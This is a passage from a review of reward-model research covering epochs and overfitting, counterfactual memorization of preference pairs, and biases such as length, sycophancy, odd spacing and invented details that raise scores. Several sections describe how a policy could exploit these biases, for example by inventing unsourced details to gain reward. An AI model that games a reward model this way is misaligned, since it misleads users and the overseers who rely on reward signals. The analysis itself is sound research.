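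The first three rows suggest a simple explanation for why the second epoch sometimes helps. They use the same model and data, so we can multiply each learning rate by the number of epochs to get a rough measure of the total amount of training:

| Learning rate × epochs, in millionths | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 60.1 |
| 3 (three epochs at 1, or one at 3) | 60.0 in both cases |
| 6 | 63.5 |
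| 9 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 55.6 |
| 40 | 52.9 |
| 60 | 49.8 |

Apart from a negligible dip of 0.1, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall. One epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave the same score as three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Similarly, in the bandit theory, the score gap for a pair seen once depends on the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The second epoch may therefore have helped mainly by making up for a low learning rate. A single epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ would test this, but the sweep doesn't include one.

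New data helped more than a second epoch. One epoch on the Tulu comparisons at 3 × 10⁻⁶ scored 60.0, and a second raised this to 63.5. Training for one epoch on both the Tulu and Skywork comparisons scored 67.9, with far fewer extra examples than the second Tulu epoch. One epoch on Skywork alone scored 65.6, and a second raised this to 66.7, still below the 67.9 from combining the datasets. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' control at a more realistic scale, but they are less well controlled because the added data differ in kind as well as quantity. Skywork's developers had selected their comparisons to produce high benchmark scores.

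Adding more comparisons isn't enough, either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested nearly all the popular public preference datasets, and no single dataset, nor all of them combined, matched its own curated mixture. Its best model, trained for one epoch, tops Malik and colleagues' benchmark table with 84.1. Which data a model is trained on seems to matter considerably more than whether it trains for one epoch or two.

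Malik and colleagues also used some of their reward models to select answers and train policies. The most overfitted reward model in the sweep, trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate, scored 5.8 points lower on the benchmark than its one-epoch counterpart. When each was used to select the best of 16 answers, the average score on a set of standard tasks was 3.5 points lower with the overfitted model. After PPO training, the difference was only 0.5 points, less than the 0.8-point difference between two reward models with identical settings.

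The small PPO difference is reassuring, but policies may still be able to exploit an overfitted reward model. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, so their results would not include any later decline. Their tasks also measure skills such as math and instruction following, and a policy could learn bad behavior in open-ended conversation without scoring lower on those tasks.

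### Five epochs, and sometimes hundreds

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models for five epochs on datasets of 18,000, 40,000 and 100,000 comparisons to study how scores change during training. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly, even at the end. They trained the reward models used for policy training only until held-out accuracy stopped improving, usually after one or two epochs.

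The result is weaker evidence against the one-epoch rule than it seems, because these reward models had not fitted most of their training data. The score gaps on the training comparisons, averaged over the second to fifth epochs, clustered around zero, and most changed little from epoch to epoch. A model that had memorized its labels would show large positive gaps. Singhal and colleagues also appear to have trained the reward models with LoRA, which would make memorizing harder because it adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. They report accuracy but not loss, so their models could have become overconfident without changing the reported results.

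Reward models for simulated robots and other control tasks often go through the data many more times. People compare short clips of behavior, and the reward model assigns a reward to each step. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) stops training when the loss levels off or after 256 epochs, a limit it rarely reaches. The researchers expected overfitting to be less of a problem for preferences between clips than for rankings built from demonstrations, which a network can learn to separate quickly.

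Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reused the same clips in many pairs. They inserted each new clip into a ranked list by binary search, then trained on every pair the list implied. A list of 100 clips needs at most 573 human judgments and yields 4,950 pairs, with each clip in 99 of them. Despite this repetition, they found that using more of the ranking information led to better policies.

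In InstructGPT, by contrast, an answer that appeared in just eight shuffled pairs caused overfitting. One relevant difference is that Choi and colleagues keep each step's reward between fixed limits, so the gap between two clips can't grow forever. Their tasks and networks are also very different from those in language modeling, so their result shows only that repetition isn't always harmful.

Generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a score, are another exception. *RLBFF* trains them for three epochs but its ordinary reward models for only one. Since a generative model samples new text on every pass, a repeated comparison isn't exactly the same training example. *RLBFF* doesn't test whether this is why generative models can be trained for more epochs.

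### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement may arise because one result concerns loss and the other accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, while loss also depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and gives every pair the same gap. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is 0.85, a confidence of 70%. If further training widens every gap to 3, the loss rises to 0.95, above the 0.69 for scoring both answers equally, while accuracy stays at 70%. This could explain why Ouyang and colleagues saw the loss get clearly worse while Singhal and colleagues saw little change in accuracy.

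A higher loss doesn't always mean a less useful model. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on examples written by people, the validation loss started to rise after one epoch. They trained for 16 anyway, because people's ratings of the answers kept improving. These models were policies, but the same may be true of reward models, depending on how they are used. For example, multiplying every score by three doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. In reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, it has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient by three, unless developers rescale the scores.

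This explanation accounts for only part of the evidence. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, accuracy fell as the loss rose, and in Malik and colleagues' sweep, extra epochs at the highest learning rate lowered accuracy by several points. The sweep also measured accuracy on new kinds of questions with mostly objective answers, whereas Ouyang and colleagues tested on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. A second epoch could make a reward model worse at predicting its annotators' choices and better at spotting factual errors. Testing this would require both measurements on the same models.

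Learning rate is the best-tested explanation, since Malik and colleagues varied it together with the number of epochs and found that the effect of additional epochs depended on it. It is also consistent with Cohere's collapse, because the first-stage peak of 4 × 10⁻⁵ is twice the highest rate Malik and colleagues tested. But rates aren't directly comparable across projects with different batch sizes and networks. Singhal and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of only four comparisons and saw no significant drop in accuracy after five epochs.

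The shuffling experiment by Ouyang and colleagues directly tested the effect of repeating prompts and answers, although it may also have changed the number of updates. Such repetition is common in preference data. In Bai and colleagues' dataset, for example, one conversation typically supplied about four comparisons. Two projects that both report one epoch may therefore have repeated the same text a very different number of times.

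The evidence on label noise is indirect. Gao and colleagues had noise-free labels and saw no harm from four epochs, while Zhu and colleagues drew labels at random from a gold model's probabilities and saw overfitting after one to two. The experiments also differed in their data and networks, so noise isn't the only possible explanation for the different results. Malik and colleagues deliberately reversed the labels for some reward models, but they did this to get bad reward models for comparison, not as part of their epoch sweep. A proper test would add different known shares of wrong labels to one dataset and repeat the epoch sweep for each share.

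Dataset size and model size remain largely untested as explanations. Memorization is easier with a larger network or a smaller dataset. Yet Singhal and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy with as few as 18,000 comparisons, and Cohere reported a collapse while working with millions. Gao and colleagues tested reward models of many sizes but averaged their four-epoch control results across sizes. Malik and colleagues ran their sweep only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

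## Measuring which comparisons a reward model memorizes

A training loss that drops at the start of each epoch shows that a reward model remembers some of its comparisons, but not which ones. Identifying them requires comparing models that trained on a given preference pair with models that didn't. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Ivo Verhoeven, Pushkar Mishra and Ekaterina Shutova did this for about 195,000 pairs. As far as they know, nobody had studied memorization in reward models before.

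### Counterfactual memorization

Their measure is counterfactual memorization, an idea from a 2020 paper by Vitaly Feldman. For a single pair, it is

memorization = average score when trained on the pair − average score when the pair is held out

where the score is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the person actually chose. Suppose that models trained on a pair give the chosen answer a probability of 0.95 on average, and models that never saw the pair give it 0.40. The memorization score is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. What the models learned from other pairs points slightly the wrong way here, so they get this pair right only because they trained on it.

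The measure reflects changes in confidence as well as accuracy. If training on a pair widens the score gap from 0.5 to 3, the probability rises from 62% to 95%. The memorization score is then 0.33, even though the model ranks the pair correctly with or without that training.

The difference also hides how well the model does overall, as these invented cases show:

| Trained on the pair | Pair held out | Memorization | What happened |
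|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Other pairs were enough to learn from |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | The model needed this pair's label |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | The model stayed undecided |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | The model stayed wrong |

The researchers therefore plot every pair on a memorization map, with the trained score on the horizontal axis and the held-out score on the vertical axis. Pairs on the diagonal have a memorization score of zero. Pairs in the top right corner are easy whether or not the model trained on them, and the most strongly memorized pairs are in the bottom right corner.

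### Twenty-five models per dataset

Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, because training one model with and one without each pair would take far too much compute. Every pair appears in 20 subsets and is missing from five. They left out whole users, because a user's other choices could help a model predict the missing one. They also arranged the subsets so that any two users were missing together from at most three of the five.

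In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked with 21 different language models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The first turn of a conversation offers up to four answers, usually from different models, and later turns offer two from the model that gave the highest-rated answer. This gives 57,900 pairs. COMMUNITY is a subset of a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It covers 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. At each turn, they picked a favorite among four answers, all from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each turn gives three pairs, with the favorite preferred to each of the other answers, so 45,800 turns yield about 137,000 pairs.

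All the main reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained them with LoRA, adjusting 22.5 million added weights, about 2% of the total. Earlier studies generally found that models trained with LoRA memorize less than models whose weights are all trained. But the researchers deliberately trained for three epochs, past the point of best validation accuracy, so the maps describe overtrained models.

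On both maps, most pairs cluster in the top right corner. Nearly all lie below the diagonal, as expected if training on a pair helps, and strongly memorized pairs are rare. The position of any single pair is imprecise because an average over five held-out runs can have a standard error as large as 0.22. Averages over thousands of pairs are much more reliable.

To check whether model size mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair. They report the comparison for PRISM, where the two models' scores correlated strongly and the same kinds of features predicted memorization. The larger model did slightly better on pairs it had trained on and barely better on held-out ones, so it memorized slightly more. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one tiny model,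 but it provides little evidence about models with more than 10 billion parameters, as the researchers acknowledge, or about training without LoRA.

### Predicting memorization from a pair's features

To find out what memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer with 84 automatically annotated features. These cover length and complexity, emotion, politeness, the type of statement, whether the answer complies with the request, and whether it flatters the user. For each pair, they took the difference in these features between the chosen and rejected answers. They then added the datasets' information about the users, the models and the strength of each preference.

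A small neural network learned to predict the trained score, the held-out score and the memorization score from these features. On pairs it hadn't seen, it explained 56% of the variance in trained scores on PRISM and 63% on COMMUNITY. It explained 52% and 38% of the variance in held-out scores, and 39% and 33% in memorization scores. Much of the remaining variance could be noise from having so few runs.

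The researchers used Shapley values to divide the credit for each prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. For any pair, the values add up to the difference between that pair's prediction and the average prediction. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution.

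| Feature group | PRISM: trained | PRISM: held out | PRISM: memorization | COMMUNITY: trained | COMMUNITY: held out | COMMUNITY: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User characteristics | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
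| Compliance, refusal, disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The strongest predictors of memorization come from the datasets' own records, not from the 84 annotated features. The reward models never saw most of these records directly. All of these results are associations, because nobody changed a feature and retrained the models to see whether memorization changed too.

### Strong preferences

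On both datasets, reward models do much better on pairs they trained on when the person's preference was strong. Preference strength matters less for held-out pairs. On PRISM, scores on trained pairs rise steadily with the gap between the user's two ratings, but the gap contributes close to nothing to scores on held-out pairs, except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. In their view, an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize the subtle or controversial ones. They suggest that the models do the opposite because widening the score gap on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the loss.

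The loss on a single pair doesn't favor easy cases, though. Its slope is almost three times as steep for a pair the model ranks wrongly by 1 point (0.73) as for a pair it ranks correctly by 1 point (0.27). A more likely explanation is that strong preferences tend to agree with one another while close calls conflict. In the bandit theory, a score gap keeps growing when all the evidence favors one side and settles when the evidence is mixed.

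The pattern might also depend on when training stops. The researchers continued five runs for ten epochs and concluded from the loss curves that the models eventually memorized every pair, so strong preferences may just be the ones a model memorizes first.

PRISM has a more specific problem, which is that the strength of preference is part of the training loss. Following a recipe from Meta's Llama 2, the researchers sorted the rating gaps into four groups and gave each group a margin m of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Llama 2's loss is

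−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

so a pair in the top group needs a score gap 1 point wider than a pair in the bottom group to reach the same loss. Widening a gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 73% to 88%. The loss demands this only for pairs in the training set, so it could produce high memorization scores for strong preferences by itself. (The paper prints the margin with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect, but this looks like a typo because it says the method matches Llama 2's.)

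The rating gap alone explains 30% of the variance in held-out scores on PRISM, nearly as much as the 36% it explains in trained scores, so the claim that reward models can't recognize easy pairs when they are held out is also too strong. The gap's Shapley value for held-out pairs may be small because other features, such as which model wrote the answer, carry the same information. The figures for single feature groups are a little puzzling, however, because length and complexity explain none of the variance by themselves, despite having the second-largest Shapley value for held-out pairs.

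The association is even stronger in COMMUNITY, whose loss includes no margin, but this doesn't settle the matter. COMMUNITY's users gave no ratings, so strength of preference was estimated from how far different users agreed about the same answers. A reward model isn't told who is judging, so it must give one probability for a pair however many people judged it. If six out of ten users prefer answer A, the best-fitting probability is 60%, and the average probability given to the users' actual choices is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If all ten agree, the average can approach 1. Trained scores therefore have to rise with agreement, whichever comparisons the network tends to memorize.

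Leaving out a user also doesn't hold out the pairs that other users judged too, because those users' labels stay in the training data. The paper estimates that about 2% of conversations in COMMUNITY start from a pre-generated prompt instead of one the user wrote, but the codebook that Zhang and colleagues published for the full dataset, in all languages, lists 62,295 such conversations out of 90,256, or 69%. If the English subset is similar, about a quarter of its turns use shared prompts. For those turns, the held-out scores are probably too high and the memorization scores too low.

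Pairs that only one person judged don't have this problem, but if the estimate treats a single vote as complete agreement, these pairs will combine apparently strong preferences with high memorization and could create the association on their own. So COMMUNITY avoids the flaw in PRISM's loss but isn't a clean replication. Recomputing the result separately for shared and unshared prompts would help.

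### Who wrote the answer, and who judged it

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization is which language model wrote each answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but they evidently picked up differences in style. On unseen pairs, they tend to favor the answer from a model that usually wins. They memorize pairs in which a usually weaker model wins, doing badly on such a pair if it was held out but only moderately badly if they trained on it.

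It is partly fair to call this an artifact of the dataset, because people did prefer some models' answers. The reward models' ranking of the 21 models agrees closely with the users' ranking (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is between 0.81 and 0.85), and a good reward model would show some of the same pattern. But a model's typical style doesn't help compare two answers from the same model. The reward models' scores fell substantially on such pairs, even on those they had trained on. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both depend on these comparisons, because all the candidate answers come from one policy.

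In COMMUNITY, users who had at most finished secondary school supplied 22% of the pairs, and reward models did much worse on those pairs when they were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Their recruitment did differ, since nearly all of them joined in a second wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran to reach groups that were underrepresented in the first.

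The data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the reward models memorized this trait by inferring it from users' prompts and preferences. The models also did worse on this group's pairs after training on them, so the group's choices may have been harder to predict. A model has to memorize hard-to-predict labels to fit them, whether or not it can tell who gave them. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so it is impossible to tell which one matters. A simple test would be to check whether a user's recruitment wave can be predicted from the reward model's internal vectors.

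### General rules and memorized exceptions

Length and compliance affect a reward model's performance more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. On PRISM, reward models do well on an unseen pair when the person chose the longer, more complex answer and badly when the person chose the shorter one. Training on the pair removes much of this difference. The models also readily favor answers that comply with a request, but they have to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models apply simple rules too widely and memorize the exceptions.

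More surprisingly, reward models did worse on held-out pairs in both datasets when only the chosen answer flattered the user by accepting their framing without question. The models had to memorize this preference, so it doesn't seem to be one of their general rules. On PRISM, though, they did favor answers that validated the user's feelings.

The evidence about length comes almost entirely from PRISM. There, the difference in the number of distinct words correlates at −0.95 with that feature's contribution to memorization, so longer chosen answers need less memorizing. On COMMUNITY, the correlation is 0.07. Refusals are too rare in COMMUNITY to study.

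Memorized exceptions don't prove that a reward model applies a rule too widely, either. A model that relied on factual accuracy to exactly the right degree would still get a held-out pair wrong whenever someone chose the less accurate answer, and training on that pair would still raise the pair's score. The memorization map therefore helps identify the rules a reward model uses, but it can't show that the model relies too much on one of them.

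All these features came from lists that people had written in advance, so the researchers also searched for features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe its input with a few active variables out of a larger set. For each pair, the input was the difference between the original language model's internal vectors for the two answers. The autoencoder had 32 variables, with about four active at a time, and learned both to reconstruct this difference and to predict which of four regions of the memorization map the pair came from. GPT-5 then described each variable from examples, and a smaller model checked the descriptions on other pairs.

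On PRISM, the results fit the account above. The chosen answers tend to be long, neutral and compliant in easy pairs, and brief, sometimes a single word, in strongly memorized pairs. In pairs with middling scores, people often choose an answer that takes sides on a political controversy. On COMMUNITY, the regions were hard to tell apart, and formatting came up in all of them.

This is modest support. The autoencoder used the same pairs and memorization scores as the regression, so it can't correct errors in either. Many of its variables meant nearly the same thing, and the researchers, who struggled to reproduce the features found in the study that introduced the method, call their conclusions from it tentative.

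### Are strong preferences better training data?

Reward models may waste capacity on strong preferences, but Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend removing weak preferences from the training data. They trained a reward model on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each training pair, and discarded the pairs with the smallest gaps. They then trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs and used it to train a policy.

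GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the human-preferred answers in the test set. The table gives the policies' win rates, with the best result for each kind of filtering.

| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% (keeping 40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% (keeping 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% (keeping 50%) |

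Picking the best of several subset sizes inflates the results for both kinds of filtering, but the largest-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size. Win rates tended to fall when the subsets were too small, perhaps because the model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Lin and colleagues compare the loss under a single yes-or-no label with the loss that many repeated labels would give. They derive that the error shrinks as preferences become stronger and more uniform. But their formula treats the preference probability and the score gap as independent, although they define one by the other. Without that step, the error for a pair with gap d is

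d / (1 + e^d)

This is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3. By this measure, pairs with the smallest gaps do almost no harm.

A better reason to discard small-gap pairs is that their labels are unreliable. When GPT-4 repeatedly judged 512 pairs, it agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Even so, discarding small-gap pairs mainly made the new reward models more confident and barely changed their accuracy on held-out comparisons.

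The two papers' findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues studied which pairs to include, while Verhoeven and colleagues studied what a model does with the pairs it gets. The papers also measured different gaps. The gap between a user's ratings describes the user, but the gap between a reward model's scores on its own training data also reflects memorization. A pair can have a large score gap because it is obvious or because the model has memorized it, and the filter keeps both kinds. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between margins from an external reward model and margins computed from a policy's own probabilities, so "high-margin" pairs in one paper may not be high-margin in another.

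The advice conflicts. Verhoeven and colleagues want training objectives that encourage models to memorize pairs with weak preferences. This makes sense if the labels reflect a real but subtle difference, but if the two answers are about equally good, memorizing the label only makes the model overconfident.

Evidence from DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, mostly favors leaving hard pairs out. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a pair's difficulty by its loss when held out of training, so its hard pairs resemble those low on the memorization map. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave better policies with four starting models. Presenting the pairs from easy to hard added little, so most of the benefit came from dropping the hard ones.

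Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. That test can't rule out near-ties, for which neither label is right. But the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that a larger model can learn from some of the hard pairs.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a way to combine the two positions. They rank each pair by

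size of the reward model's score gap − size of the policy's current gap

A pair ranks highly if one answer is clearly better and the policy doesn't yet distinguish the two. An easy pair drops down the list once the policy has learned it, which would prevent the waste that Verhoeven and colleagues describe. Near-ties rank low from the start. In DPO-style training, selecting 40% of the data this way worked better than using either gap alone. The method still relies on the reward model that supplies the target gap, and nobody in these studies tested it on training reward models.

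It is still an open question for reward models how many weak preferences are subtle and how many are ties. Collecting repeated labels for each pair, instead of just one, can distinguish the two. For 2,582 prompts in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. If new judges also favor the same answer by a small majority, the preference is worth learning, but only with a small score gap.

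## Testing which surface features raise a reward model's score

Memorization maps can't show whether a feature changes the score. The reward models that gave longer answers higher scores on PRISM, for example, might have been responding to length itself or to the extra information that long answers tend to contain. Statistical controls can separate the two only if someone has measured the information. A more direct test is to change one property of an answer while keeping its content the same, then score both versions.

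### How a controlled edit works

For a property such as length, the test estimates

effect = average of [score with the property − score without it]

where both scores in each pair are for the same prompt and the same content. If the average is above zero, the property itself raises the score.

In practice, a language model does the editing, and it may also fix typos or smooth the wording. Suppose that extra length adds 0.3 points to the score and the editor's polish adds 0.5. A researcher who compares the original with the edited answer would measure a difference of 0.8 and wrongly attribute all of it to length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by editing twice. GPT-4o lengthens an answer, then shortens the lengthened version, and the researchers compare the scores of these two rewrites. Both rewrites have the polish, so the difference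 in this example would be close to 0.3.

Another test edits the prompt and keeps the answer identical. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps a demographic attribute in the prompt and scores the same answer with each version. A recent Skywork reward model gave systematically higher scores when the attribute was white or male.

This doesn't necessarily affect a policy, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out when training compares answers to that prompt. More importantly, the reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, so a policy can raise its score by tailoring its answers to the user's demographic group.

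### Five features, judged by models and by people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork dataset, scored pairs of responses to these questions.

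Three people also judged every pair, and their majority vote decided the winner. The table shows how often each side chose the version with more of the feature. The last column is calculated from the paper's agreement rates and leaves out pairs without a majority winner.

| Feature | Reward models | People | Pairs with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 40 of 95 |
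| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | 56 of 98 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% | 19 of 85 |

The right baseline for a reward model's preference is how often people prefer the same feature, not 50%. The reward models nearly always preferred structured answers, but so did people. The models chose answers with jargon less than half the time, but still more than twice as often as people did.

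A reward model can prefer lists as often as people do but for the wrong questions. People preferred the less structured answer in 10 of 95 pairs. The reward models' choices differed from people's on about 12 pairs, which means they matched people's choices on only about four of those ten. For jargon, their choices differed from people's on more than half the pairs. The expected figure for unrelated choices is 48%, so there was no sign that the models favored technical language when people did.

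These pair-by-pair comparisons are only as reliable as the human verdicts. All three judges agreed on 14 of the 89 length pairs, fewer than the 22 or so expected from coin flips. A perfect reward model would therefore often disagree with the majority on length, and the same is true of sycophancy. The overall rates are more reliable because errors on individual pairs partly cancel out. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and they had already described a preference for vague answers as a clear flaw.

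Some of the edits also changed more than the feature being tested. In the paper's example of length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol. In its example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labeled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. Vague answers may therefore have scored higher partly because of their structure.

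### How far the biases come from the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to look for a source of reward models' biases. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn to favor both features from these labels.

The researchers then measured how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the edited pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The signs are opposite, so the model tended to choose responses with these features, while people tended slightly to choose responses without them.

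The training data don't explain all of this. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on edited pairs. People mostly chose the shorter version in those pairs, but the reward models preferred the longer one. This preference may come from the language model that a reward model starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that ten leading reward models inherit some of their values this way, though the study concerns values and not length.

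All four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models used the same dataset, so their study can't show what would happen if the labels changed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this for one feature they had discovered automatically. Their method combines an autoencoder, which the memorization study later adapted, with a regression that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

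The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. In LMArena, where the public votes between responses from two anonymous models, Markdown formatting was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusing a request with a win rate 31 points lower. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters chose the unsafe alternative.

Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these votes. It correctly answered 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on other skills stayed within the margin of error. Only the labels had changed, so this is good evidence that the reward model learned the preference from the data.

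The other features are correlated with people's choices, and Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn these correlations even if the features don't cause the choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. A reward model could fit the same labels by penalizing every mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about the environment.

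### Searching for biases nobody listed

Controlled edits require somebody to name the feature first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave this job to language models. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads several answers to a prompt with their scores and proposes features that seem more common in high-scoring answers.
2. Another model edits answers to add or remove each feature.
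3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, proposes variations on them, and repeats.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's average score but the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The final tests used editing models from three companies, which are less likely than models from a single company to make the same accidental changes.

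Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model at the top of Malik and colleagues' benchmark table. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidates in seven of them. Ten of the candidates held up on new prompts under a strict statistical test for both the reward model and the judge.

The most surprising candidate was extra space between words, in answers about politics. The search reached it by accident, because one of the sampled answers contained a typo:

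| Round | Proposed feature | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalized the first two features, so testing only those two would have missed the bias. The same preference appeared on most, but not all, of the other conversational topics.

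A more worrying bias appeared with questions about events that never happened. The search proposed adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official, so the researchers tested invented details in general. These raised the score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 92% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. The judge preferred the responses with invented details in only 16% of pairs.

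The two biases pose different risks during reinforcement learning. A policy is unlikely to try triple spaces, so it may never be rewarded for them, but language models already invent details, so training can easily reinforce that habit.

The results also depended on the topic. On a broad mix of prompts, only bold text, out of seven formatting features, raised the reward model's score. On requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly. An audit that averages over all prompts can miss such a bias. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for editing reward models, therefore identifies which attributes matter most for each new dataset.

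The search can miss biases too. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases, the first step found them most reliably if some sampled answers had the feature and others didn't. That step can't propose a feature that never appears in the samples, although later variations may find it, as they did with spacing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a different search on just 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model and found six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

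### Which model wrote the answer

A reward model may also respond to a whole style instead of a single feature. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which model wrote the answer. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in five existing reward models by comparing the models' scores with human votes.

The votes came from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which gives each language model an Elo rating, as in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to the other's. The researchers scored many models' answers to 805 questions and calculated the win rates that the scores implied. They measured the mismatch as

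|reward model's win rate − human win rate| / max(human win rate, 1 − human win rate)

In general, models with higher ratings got higher scores. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which sometimes outscored much stronger models. Its mismatch against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models, and was above 0.5 for four of them. If people preferred the Gemma model's answers 40% of the time, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean that the reward model scored them higher 78% of the time.

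The researchers picked this pair because it had the largest mismatch, so these figures are close to a worst case. The design also doesn't hold content fixed, and the human votes were on different questions. The comparison therefore shows that reward models overrate certain models' answers, but not which property of those answers is responsible.

The overrated models had all gone through preference optimization, which favors whatever was rated highly in preference data and so may have taught them to produce features that reward models overrate. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also report that five high-quality reward models are biased toward particular models' styles, and that biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on removing them.

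### Familiar questions and benchmark scores

If reward models rely on patterns from their training data, they should do worse on unfamiliar material. The best-known evidence that they do is RewardBench 2. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* cites the benchmark as evidence that dataset-specific shortcuts inflate test scores.

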